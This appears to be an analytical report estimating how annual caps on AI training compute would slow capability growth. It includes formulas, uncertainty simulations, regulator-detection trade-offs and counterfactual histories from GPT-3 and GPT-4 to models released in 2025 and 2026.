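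Nobody can yet test these doubling times on the best models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing caps than for predicting the length of task a model will be able to complete on a given date.

### The delay before a given gain

A growth rate also gives a delay, once the forecaster names a gain in capability. If the gain is *G* units, the delay is the difference between the time it takes with the cap and without it:

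delay in years = *G* / capped growth − *G* / uncapped growth

The next table uses a gain of 1.05 units, as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. At 0.55 units a year, developers would need about 23 months to achieve this gain. In the accelerated case, they would need 15 months without a cap, and the table shows the delay beyond those 15 months.

| Annual compute multiplier | Steady case | Proportional case | Accelerated case |
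|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 11 months | 52 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 27 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 8 months | 1 month |

In the accelerated case, developers under a cap of 2 would make this gain three months later than without the cap, but five months sooner than the old trend implies.

The delay grows in proportion to the size of the gain. For progress that would take three years at the uncapped rate, a cap of 2 causes a delay of one year in the steady case and three and a half years in the proportional case. Delays in the proportional case would be somewhat shorter in practice, because algorithmic progress would take some months to slow down.

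### How much faster algorithms would have to improve

Cutting the annual multiplier from 4.5 to 2 slows capability growth by 0.168 × ln(4.5/2) ≈ 0.136 units a year. To make up for this, the yearly gain from algorithms would have to rise from 0.297 to 0.433, an increase of 46 percent. The required increase is 23 percent for a cap of 3 and 59 percent for the 0.2 OOM target.

The 46 percent is measured in index units. In terms of compute saved, algorithmic progress would have to rise from about 5.9-fold a year to about 13-fold, or 2.25 times the old multiplier. The cap reduces annual compute growth by the same factor, from 4.5-fold to 2-fold.

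An increase of this size may already have happened once. Ho and colleagues also fitted two lines to the frontier and found growth of 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, the contribution of algorithms rose from about 0.10 to 0.44, just above the 0.433 needed to offset a cap of 2. The evidence for this break is suggestive at best. The speed-up fell slightly short of the team's threshold for an acceleration, and in tests on artificial data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average. However, later data support a faster trend since reasoning models appeared.

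At break-even, the cap would look ineffective because capability would grow at 0.55 units a year both before and after it. But without the cap, the same improvement in algorithms would have raised growth to 0.69 units a year. Anyone judging a cap from capability trends therefore also needs an estimate of how algorithms changed over the same period.

### The same calculation with 2026 data

All the inputs so far come from 2025 estimates. In newer data, the frontier score on the Epoch AI index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The September 2026 scores for the Llama families give a gain of about 11 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Fivefold growth is 0.70 orders of magnitude, so compute contributes 11 × 0.70 ≈ 7.7 of the 14 points a year, and algorithms contribute the remaining 6.3.

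| Annual compute multiplier | Steady case | Proportional case | Accelerated case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 8.5 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 15.9 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 9.6 | 17.9 |
| 4.5 | 13.5 | 13.1 | 19.8 |
| 5 (no cap) | 14.0 | 14.0 | 20.3 |

*Growth in ECI points a year.*

With the newer inputs, caps appear to slow capability growth slightly more. A cap of 2 now leaves 69 percent of capability growth in the steady case, down from 75 percent, and 43 percent in the proportional case, down from 46 percent. Algorithms would have to contribute 69 percent more each year to offset this cap, up from 46 percent. Much of the change in the steady case comes from the higher return to compute. With the older return of 9 points per tenfold increase, growth under a cap of 2 would be 10.4 points a year instead of 9.6.

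If the time horizon doubles with roughly every 5 ECI points, a cap of 2 gives doubling times of 6.2 months in the steady case and 10 months in the proportional case, compared with 4.3 months without a cap. All three are a little longer than the figures from the 2025 inputs.

The estimate of the return to compute still comes from older models that don't reason at length, and the return may have changed. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the effect of compute on MMLU-Pro scores changed between late 2022 and early 2025. The estimated effect was somewhat larger in the later periods than at the start, by 20 percent in one of them, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate change.

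The mismatch in dates is more worrying. The 14 points a year cover the period since September 2024, while the fivefold annual growth in training compute is an average since 2020. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. If the compute behind the 14 points only doubled each year, it would have contributed 3.3 points and algorithms 10.7. A cap of 2 would then not have slowed capability growth, because compute was already growing at the permitted rate.

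One-off improvements can also offset some of a cap's effect. In an analysis of several capability measures, Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought an immediate jump as well as a faster trend. The fitted lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models are almost 5 ECI points apart in September 2024. With the 2026 inputs, a cap of 2 reduces growth by 4.4 points a year in the steady case. Another jump of that size would make up for about the first 13 months of such a cap, even if the yearly trend stayed the same.

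### Common arithmetic mistakes

The easiest mistake is to mix logarithm bases. The slope is 0.168 for natural logarithms, 0.387 for base 10 and 0.116 for base 2. Someone who multiplies 0.168 by log₁₀(2) gets growth of 0.35 under a cap of 2. If they make the same error at 4.5, the cap appears to reduce growth by 0.06 units a year instead of 0.14. Multiplying 0.387 by ln(2) gives growth of 0.57, so the cap appears to have no effect. Entering 4.5 is an easy check for both errors, since the result should be 0.55.

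The slope also has to be in the same units as the capability trend. A slope of 0.168 on Ho and colleagues' scale corresponds to about 4 ECI points, so adding 0.116 of their units to a trend in ECI points without converting them would make compute seem almost irrelevant.

Forecasters can also count algorithmic gains twice. Effective compute already includes these gains, so a forecaster who puts its growth into the formula should leave out the separate 0.297. If algorithms improve 5.9-fold a year, effective compute under a cap of 2 grows 11.7-fold, and 0.168 × ln(11.7) gives the correct 0.41. Adding 0.297 again gives 0.71, the same result as in the accelerated case, where the algorithmic gain doubles.

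To halve the growth in log compute, the annual multiplier must fall from 4.5 to its square root, about 2.12. Halving the multiplier itself, to 2.25, is another mistake. Comparing percentage growth rates is even more misleading. A cap of 2 keeps 46 percent of compute growth on the logarithmic scale that matters for capability, but the fall from 350 percent growth a year to 100 percent makes it look as if only 29 percent remains.

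Even a cap that halves compute growth won't halve capability growth unless algorithmic progress slows too. In the steady case, with the 2025 inputs, a multiplier of 2.12 would leave capability growing at 77 percent of its trend rate. If training compute were frozen, capability would still grow by 0.297 units a year, or 54 percent of the trend rate. To halve capability growth in the steady case, the largest training run would have to shrink by about 12 percent every year.

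## How uncertain the converted figure is

In the steady case, a cap of 2 leaves capability growing at 0.41 index units a year. That figure depends on a few fitted numbers and assumes that the returns to compute follow a straight line and that the past trend continues. A break in the trend could make the figure useless, but errors in the Chinchilla constants barely affect it.

### Errors in the fitted numbers

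A published scaling law can fit its own data poorly, as the Chinchilla law did. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the results of 240 training runs from a chart in the original paper and refitted the same formula.

| Quantity | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| Exponent for model size | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
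| Exponent for data | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Resulting exponent for compute | 0.155 | 0.178 | about 0.007, if the two errors above are independent |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss | 0.227 | 0.157 | |

The standard errors of the fitted constants come from bootstrapping. The team drew 240 runs at random from the original 240, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, refitted the formula, and repeated this 4,000 times. The spread of the results indicates how much an estimate depends on which runs are in the data, but not whether the formula itself is right.

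Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the best model size grows as compute to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. The refit's 80 percent interval for that power is about 50 times as wide. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so the original precision would have required about 600,000 runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500. One of the team's lead authors later explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. The paper also printed the data exponent as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

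Besiroglu's team had to read each run's loss from its colour on the chart, which is accurate only to about 0.01. In *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, Sun and Xiao (2026) avoided that error by decoding 115 runs from the coordinates stored in another chart's file. Their interval was centred on 0.50 and was 0.045 wide, more than 40 times the original width.

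With the refit's higher exponent, a year of growth at the 0.2 OOM target removes 7.9 percent of the reducible loss instead of 6.9 percent, but the higher floor leaves less loss to remove. For a model like Chinchilla, the loss reduction that the target prevents in its first year, compared with fivefold growth, falls from 0.034 to 0.027.

Another common fitting method introduces an error even when the data are perfect. Researchers train models of several sizes with the same compute, fit a parabola to their losses, and take its lowest point as the best size. The true curve is lopsided unless the exponents for model size and data are equal, so the parabola's lowest point is slightly off. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found an error of about 4 percent for the Chinchilla law when the tested sizes range from a sixteenth of the best size to 16 times it. The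 error can be larger in real experiments, because the tested sizes often aren't centred on the best one. On Meta's Llama 3 data, the method overestimates the best amount of training text by about 60 percent and would waste 6.5 percent of the compute budget, which is less than two months of growth under the 0.2 OOM target.

The numbers that convert compute into capability are much less certain. Across the three Llama families, *k* ranges from 0.12 to 0.20. Ho and colleagues' 95 percent interval for the yearly index gain at fixed compute is 0.12 to 0.48 with the Llama value of *k*, 0.05 to 0.47 with the Llama 2 value, and 0.24 to 0.49 with the Llama 3.1 value. In terms of compute saved, the same results range from no gain to 50-fold a year.

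The second range is so wide because converting an index gain into a saving means dividing by *k* and then taking an exponential. A gain of 0.30 corresponds to a 4.5-fold saving if *k* is 0.20 and a 12-fold saving if it is 0.12. Estimates based on task length have the same problem. The 3.5-fold figure from Whitfill and colleagues has a 95 percent interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Changing their exponent from 0.454 to 0.60 would lower the estimate to about 1.8-fold, and changing it to 0.30 would raise the estimate to about 13-fold. Forecasters can avoid much of this widening by keeping the algorithmic gain in index units throughout.

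Using more models doesn't solve the problem. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from every model with a known amount of training compute and got 0.22, with a narrow interval of 0.19 to 0.24. But that sample mixes models from different years, so the estimate is probably too high. In direct comparisons of models with similar compute, the index rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of 0.4.

### A curve instead of a straight line

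In the version that Whitfill and colleagues fitted with declining returns, the exponent that links compute to task length changes with scale:

exponent = *c* × *C*^*ρ*

If *ρ* is zero, the exponent is constant and the graph is a straight line on log scales. The best fit had a negative *ρ*, so each tenfold increase in compute lengthens tasks by a smaller factor than the last. The team then re-estimated how much experiments contribute to better methods, so that the curved version still matched OpenAI's past progress.

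Both versions fit past data reasonably well, but their forecasts differ widely. Under OpenAI's projected compute slowdown, a one-week horizon arrives two years later with the straight line and seven years later with the curve. With declining returns, reaching that milestone takes more compute, and developers must accumulate most of the extra after growth has slowed. The team therefore treats the straight-line delays as a lower bound if returns decline.

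This conclusion depends on how better methods enter the formula. Whitfill and colleagues multiply compute by the algorithmic gain before applying the curve, so a flatter curve reduces the capability gained from both. On the index scale, halving *k* while effective compute grew as before would halve all capability growth. In the steady case, a cap of 2 would then delay a gain as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 by 15 months instead of 8. If methods instead add a fixed 0.297 units a year regardless of *k*, halving *k* shortens the delay to 6 months, because compute contributes less to progress. Nobody has enough data to tell which description is better at the frontier.

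The shape of the trend over time is also uncertain. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date and checked how well it predicted the next six months. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on the three measures where progress had sped up, but on any one measure several accelerating curves did about as well. Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

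### When the trend breaks

In a retrospective test, Ho and colleagues took the frontier trend on the capability index as of September 2024 and extended it by a year. The resulting forecast was slightly too low, and the shortfall was larger when they included models from before 2023. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

The miss is clearer in newer data from Epoch AI, which fits a separate line to non-reasoning models. In mid-December 2024, the 90 percent prediction interval around that line ran from about 129 to 139 points. OpenAI's o1, released on 17 December, scored 143. By August 2025 the line would have reached about 138, while GPT-5 scored 150. An interval based on how far earlier models' scores fell from the line covers similar models, but it can easily miss models trained in a new way.

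Breaks are also hard to date afterwards. Epoch AI dates this one to April 2024, with a 90 percent interval from March 2023 to August 2024, and growth may have sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1. Two lines fit better than one in 80 to 90 percent of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion. Epoch AI did not test two lines against smooth exponential growth in that analysis, so the change may have been more gradual than "break" suggests.

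### Carrying the errors through by simulation

A forecaster can combine these errors by repeating the conversion thousands of times with different plausible inputs. For a cap of 2, one simple version works like this:

1. Draw a value for the uncapped trend from a normal distribution centred on 0.55 units a year. A standard deviation of 0.056 roughly matches the 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67 that Ho and colleagues report.
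2. Draw *k* from a normal distribution centred on 0.168, with a standard deviation of 0.04, about the spread among the Llama families.
3. Calculate the algorithmic gain as the trend minus *k* × ln(4.5).
4. Draw the share of that gain that depends on compute growth, from 0 (the steady case) to 1 (the proportional case), with all values equally likely.
5. Calculate growth under the cap, repeat 10,000 times, and discard the highest and lowest 5 percent of the results.

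The third step links the errors in *k* and the algorithmic gain because the contributions of compute and methods must add up to the trend. Drawing the two separately produces impossible combinations, such as a high *k* with a high algorithmic gain, which together imply growth well above any observed. It also makes the result look less certain than it is.

| Simulation for a cap of 2 | Median growth a year | 90% interval |
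|---|---|---|
| Steady case, errors linked | 0.41 | 0.31 to 0.52 |
| Steady case, errors drawn separately | 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.56 |
| Unknown dependence on compute, errors linked | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.44 |
| The same, with a one-in-five chance that the algorithmic gain doubles | 0.35 | 0.23 to 0.64 |

The one-in-five chance of a break is only an illustration, but including it raises the top of the interval from 0.44 to 0.64, above the old uncapped trend of 0.55. In the third row, about half of the variance comes from not knowing how far algorithmic progress depends on compute, two-fifths from the trend, and only about 6 percent from *k*. Measuring *k* more precisely would therefore reduce the forecast's uncertainty only slightly.

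A better estimate of *k* would help more with estimating how much a cap slows progress. In the steady case, the slowdown is *k* × ln(4.5/2), or about 0.14 units a year. An error in the trend affects the capped and uncapped paths equally, so it cancels. The 90 percent interval for the slowdown is 0.08 to 0.19 units a year, about half as wide as the interval for growth itself.

### Working backwards from a target

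A rule-maker would probably start with an acceptable rate of capability growth and look for the cap that produces it. In the steady case, solving the growth formula for the annual compute multiplier gives:

*m* = exp((target − algorithmic gain) / *k*)

For a target of 0.35 units a year, the central values give a cap of exp((0.35 − 0.297) / 0.168) ≈ 1.4. The table repeats the calculation with the other estimates from Ho and colleagues. Its last column shows how fast capability would grow if the rule-maker chose the central cap but that row's values were correct.

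| Source of the values | *k* | Algorithmic gain | Permitted multiplier | Growth under the central cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 0.168 | 0.297 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.44 |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 0.21 | 1.9 | 0.28 |

With the Llama 3.1 values, the algorithmic gain alone exceeds the target, so the largest training run would have to shrink by about a third every year. With the values for all models, it could almost double every year. Dividing by a number as small as *k* magnifies every error, so if the algorithmic gain is 0.05 units higher than expected, the permitted multiplier falls by about a quarter.

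The permitted multiplier is very uncertain even for a single model family. With the Llama value of *k*, it ranges from 0.5 to 3.6 across the 95 percent interval for the algorithmic gain. A multiplier of 0.5 would halve the compute of the largest training run each year, while 3.6 is close to the recent trend.

The assumption about research affects the multiplier just as much. In the proportional case, *k* drops out, and the permitted multiplier is 4.5^(0.35/0.55) ≈ 2.6, with a range of about 2.2 to 3.2 from uncertainty in the trend. In the accelerated case, where methods contribute 0.594 units a year, the multiplier would be 0.23, so each year's largest run could use at most 23% of the previous year's compute.

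A cap chosen this way can still be useful, because a large error in the multiplier produces a much smaller error in growth. The permitted multipliers in the table differ by a factor of almost three, but growth under the central cap stays between 0.28 and 0.44 units a year, below the old trend of 0.55. The rule-maker can be fairly confident that such a cap slows progress, provided methods don't speed up, but much less confident that it meets a target of 0.35.

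### How soon a break would be noticed

A regulator could watch the capability index and revise the cap if the trend changed. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly a regulator might detect such a change, using artificial data in which progress sped up on a known date. Each simulated model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The detection method fitted two connected lines to the best models and counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

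With moderate noise, a doubling of the pace was detected within two to three months if all models sped up. Raising the noise from half to four times its usual level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

The method's main weakness is false alarms. In tests without any acceleration, their rate averaged 38 percent and ranged from 14 to 54 percent, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If the chance of a real acceleration in a given year is 10 percent and the method always catches one, about 23 percent of alarms would be real at the average false-alarm rate.

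A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes. The 2024 speed-up, estimated at a factor of 1.95, already fell just short of the threshold of 2. A regulator could also wait for a second measure to agree, but this takes time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's original report suggested the horizon might have begun doubling every three to five months in 2024, but based this on only six data points. METR confirmed a faster trend in its 2026 update. Measures can also disagree. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in February 2026, but the capability indexes showed no matching break.

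### Safety margins and scheduled revision

One response to the uncertainty is to set a stricter cap than the central estimate suggests. The next table shows the multiplier that keeps growth at or below 0.35 units a year with a given probability, based on the steady-case simulation with linked errors and no break.

| Chance of meeting the target | Permitted multiplier | Growth if the central estimates are right |
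|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.18 |

For a 95 percent chance of success, the compute used in the largest training run would have to halve every year. If the central estimates are right, capability would then grow only half as fast as the rule-maker had considered acceptable. People would wait longer for any benefits of better models, and developers would have more reason to move work to companies or kinds of compute that the cap doesn't cover. Even this margin would offer little protection against a break in the trend. If the algorithmic gain doubled to 0.594, a multiplier of 0.5 would still leave growth at about 0.48 units a year.

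The alternative is to start near the central estimate and revise the cap on fixed dates as evidence arrives. This works better when the estimate is right, but if it is wrong, the correction comes late. Suppose the algorithmic gain doubles, and the regulator needs three months to notice and nine more to confirm the change and amend the rule. By then, capability has risen by an extra 0.3 units, equal to more than six months of progress at the old uncapped rate. A stricter cap can slow later models, but developers keep what they have already learned.

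Regular reviews also make a false alarm more likely over time. With a 38 percent false-alarm rate and five independent yearly reviews, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 91 percent even if the trend never changes. If every alarm tightened the cap, developers would face repeated unjustified cuts and find it hard to plan chip purchases and long training runs. A regulator could make an alarm trigger an investigation instead, but this would slow the response to a real acceleration.

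The two responses work better together, because an early review limits how long the margin slows progress. A regulator could begin with a multiplier of 0.9, measure the returns to compute on current models during the first year, and then loosen the cap if the measurements support the central estimates. The year of extra caution would then reduce progress by about 0.07 index units, or seven weeks of progress at the old uncapped rate.

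## What a cap imposed in 2020 or 2023 would have changed

The past six years provide a rough test of the conversion, because the actual models and their release dates are known. The calculations below apply the 0.2 OOM target starting from GPT-3 in 2020 and a cap of 2 starting from GPT-4 in 2023.

### When GPT-4's capability would have arrived

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The forum post *GPT-4 Predictions* takes an almost identical figure from Epoch AI's dataset. GPT-4's compute is less certain because OpenAI didn't publish it. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the training hardware and the length of the run, and labels the estimate low-precision. On these figures, OpenAI increased its training compute 67-fold, or 1.83 OOM, in the 2.8 years between the two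 models, which is about 4.5-fold a year.

Suppose that methods improve 3.5-fold a year whatever the cap:

1. By March 2023, growth of 0.2 OOM a year raises the limit to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. GPT-4 used 18.5 times as much, which leaves capped developers 1.27 OOM short.
3. Better methods add 0.54 OOM of effective compute a year and the cap allows another 0.20, for a total of 0.74.
4. Closing the gap takes 1.27 / 0.74 ≈ 1.7 years.

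GPT-4's capability would then have arrived in late 2024, from a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If algorithmic progress instead slows in proportion to compute growth, algorithms would match those used for GPT-4 only once the largest permitted training run used as much compute as GPT-4 did. At 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, compute would take 9.1 years to grow by the required 1.83 OOM, reaching GPT-4's level in mid-2029.

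| Algorithmic progress under the cap | Delay | Arrival of GPT-4's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold a year | 1.3 years | Mid-2024 |
| 3.5-fold a year | 1.7 years | Late 2024 |
| 2-fold a year | 2.5 years | Autumn 2025 |
| 3.5-fold before the cap, half of it dependent on compute growth | 3.2 years | Mid-2026 |
| Fully proportional to compute growth | 6.3 years | Mid-2029 |

An error in the estimate of GPT-4's compute matters much more in the proportional case. If the true figure is twice the estimate, the delay grows by 1.5 years in that case, but by only about five months if methods improve 3.5-fold a year regardless. In *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, Nardo used a higher figure for GPT-4, 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a slightly higher starting level. He calculated that OpenAI could have released the model on 29 March 2029.

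Nardo's date does not account for better methods, although the same proposal includes a rule for them. If a major innovation cuts the compute needed for a given score by some factor, regulators would multiply the counted compute of any model that uses it by the same factor. Applied to every improvement since GPT-3, this rule would cap growth in effective compute at 0.2 OOM a year. Reaching GPT-4's capability takes 3.34 OOM more effective compute than reaching GPT-3's, so it would have arrived in early 2037.

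Evidence from a real model supports the shorter delay. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* gives GPT-4 an index score of 122, level with Alibaba's Qwen2-72B from June 2024, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A cap starting from GPT-3 would have permitted a run of that size from April 2025, two years after GPT-4. But Alibaba's researchers could read about the methods behind much larger models and train on text those models had generated. Capped developers would have had neither advantage.

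### When a cap of 2 would have mattered

A cap of 2 starting from GPT-4 would have set the limit at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 and doubled it every year. The table compares the limit with published estimates of training compute. The figure for GPT-5 is based on the assumption that GPT-5 used a fifth as much compute as Grok 4.

| Model | Release | Compute, 10²⁵ FLOP | Limit, 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute as a multiple of the limit |
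|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 46 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 or 21 | 8.2 | 0.8 or 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 50 | 10.5 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 10 | 11 | 0.9 |

In 2023 the cap would have delayed only Google's Gemini Ultra, by about six months. It probably wouldn't have affected any model in 2024. Kumar and Manning list GPT-4o as that year's largest model, and it used less compute than Gemini Ultra. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead on the capability index in February 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than GPT-4.

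The cap would clearly have bound in 2025, when xAI trained Grok-3 and Grok 4. Whether it would have delayed GPT-4.5 depends on which estimate of that model's training compute is used. Epoch AI inferred the lower figure from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* says that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. That gives the higher figure, under which the cap would have postponed the model until mid-2026. The higher figure seems more likely, because Epoch AI expects in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, at about $500 million.

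There is less evidence after that. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, may have used 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, while the cap would have allowed less than seven times. By December 2026 the limit would have reached 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is enough for most of the 2026 Claude models, if McCandlish's figure is right, but not for another model trained with as much compute as Grok 4. With GPT-4o's methods and a loss floor of 0.4, OpenAI would have needed about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reduce its loss to 0.76, so the cap may have constrained OpenAI too.

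Even in 2025, the largest runs did not produce clearly better models. Grok 4 scored 2.51 on Ho and colleagues' scale, the same as o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that o3 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Without Grok 4, the frontier would have been about the same. GPT-5, released a month later, would have used just less compute than the limit allowed.

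Training compute for OpenAI's main models therefore grew at close to the rate a cap of 2 would have allowed, even though no cap was in place. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, it rose about 4.8-fold in 2.4 years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the steady case, in which methods improve regardless, predicts growth of 0.41 index units a year, and the proportional case predicts 0.24. Actual growth was 0.44, although the algorithmic gain in the formula is estimated partly from these same models' scores.

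The worked conversion gave a delay of eight months for this step under a cap of 2, even in the steady case, because it assumed that compute would otherwise grow 4.5-fold a year. OpenAI increased its training compute more slowly than that. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that earlier GPT generations each used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and that a GPT-5 on the same pattern would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. The cap would have forbidden such a run until late 2028. Comparing the cap with the 4.5-fold trend gives an estimated delay of eight months, while comparing it with what OpenAI did gives almost none.

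### A natural experiment at OpenAI

OpenAI's models improved considerably from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 while their pretraining barely advanced. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and GPT-5.2's was similar almost three years later. Over the same period, OpenAI's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 36 to 91 percent. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* puts that model at 155 on the capability index, 33 points above GPT-4, or 12 points a year. Mowshowitz attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in these years to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

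The exception makes the comparison more informative because OpenAI tried both routes at about the same time. The last column estimates what extra compute would have added with no change in methods, based on the return to compute within the Llama families.

| Model | Compute relative to GPT-4 | Index gain over GPT-4 | Gain expected from compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 10 times | 0.49 | 0.39 |
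| o3 | under 3 times | 0.91 | under 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | about 5 times | 1.05 | 0.26 |

GPT-4.5 gained slightly more than its size would suggest. o3 gained nearly twice as much with less than a third of the compute. If GPT-4.5's training compute was only at the lower estimate, compute explains 0.19 of its gain, but o3's advantage remains. Anthropic's index scores sped up only in late 2025. If Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later than OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suspects, the timing gives some support to the idea that the new training method caused both accelerations.

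Reasoning training also used very little compute at first, so a cap on the largest run would hardly have affected it. According to Epoch AI, developers had typically used 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Tripling post-training compute therefore raised the total by only 2 percent, yet Epoch AI judges that it helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new kind of post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind.

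Developers can't keep scaling up post-training with so little extra compute indefinitely. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, it rises from 1 percent of pretraining compute to 100 percent in eight months. Once the two are equal, tripling post-training compute doubles the total, which uses up a year's allowance under a cap of 2. The years from 2023 to 2025 may therefore show the effect of a cap at an unusually favourable moment, just as a new source of progress that required little compute appeared.

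The rest of OpenAI's compute also grew. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly a 17-fold increase. About half of it went to research and training in 2025, and a larger share the year before. The episode therefore resembles a cap on single training runs with no limit on research, and one would expect the steady case to perform well under those conditions. It provides almost no evidence about a cap on all research compute, because OpenAI did not hold its compute for experiments constant.

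OpenAI also chose this path, whereas a cap would have imposed it. Epoch AI argues that the company focused on post-training because the returns were better there and because competition left little time for a larger run. A developer forced to stop scaling when it has no better option should expect to lose more. Larger models may also have helped even though loss stayed flat. Epoch AI notes that a developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, in which case it isn't clear which model's compute should count. If GPT-4.5 did this for GPT-5, a cap that blocked GPT-4.5 would have slowed GPT-5 as well.

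### Money, rivals and chips

All these dates depend on the assumption that a capped world would otherwise have looked like ours, which is least plausible for the 2020 cap. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 on GPT-3.5, which took roughly as much compute to train as Qwen2-72B. Under the 0.2 OOM target, a model of that quality would have arrived about eight months later if methods kept improving 3.5-fold a year, and in spring 2025 in the proportional case. The investment that followed ChatGPT would probably have come later too. A chatbot built on a slightly weaker model might have caught on anyway, but investors might also have put their money elsewhere, and some researchers would have followed the money.

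Lower investment would have paid for fewer researchers and experiments, which would have slowed algorithmic progress even if the cap covered only training runs. If annual progress had fallen from 3.5-fold to 2-fold as a result, GPT-4's capability would have been delayed by 2.5 years instead of 1.7. But researchers who couldn't scale up might have found the Chinchilla ratio or reasoning training sooner. We can't tell from the historical record which effect would have been larger.

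A cap would also have affected chips. Kumar and Manning use a forecast in which AI compute grows 3.4-fold a year: 1.35-fold from more chips, 1.65-fold from better chips and 1.5-fold from a rising share of chips going to AI work. The forecast attributes the rising share to data centres that developers finance with revenue from highly capable models. Less capable models would have brought in less revenue to spend on chips and given manufacturers less reason to design chips for AI.

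Competition also makes the effect of the later cap uncertain. According to The Decoder, the lead on the capability index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. If a cap had stopped one company's largest run, another company would often have had a nearly equal model within weeks. But a company that expected a cap might have rushed to complete one very large run to raise the starting level. Nardo fixed the starting level at an earlier date because, if the limit started from the day of the agreement, anyone who wanted a looser limit would gain by delaying the talks.

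### Unused hardware and the jump after a cap

A cap on training runs doesn't stop companies from buying chips. If the supply of computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, while the largest permitted run grows 1.58-fold, the ratio of supply to the largest run rises tenfold in five years. If the cap instead lets runs double each year, the ratio rises threefold. Researchers call this accumulated capacity a compute overhang, because a developer could use it at once if the cap ended or if the developer violated the cap.

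OpenAI's real hardware shows how large the overhang could become. If OpenAI had given half of the chips it had at the end of 2025 to one training run for 100 days, the run would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This assumes that an H100 has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that peak.

| Rule in force until the end of 2025 | Largest permitted run | Possible increase | Index gain at the Llama rate |
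|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 OOM a year from GPT-3 | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 700-fold | 1.1 |
| Cap of 2 from GPT-4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 20-fold | 0.5 |

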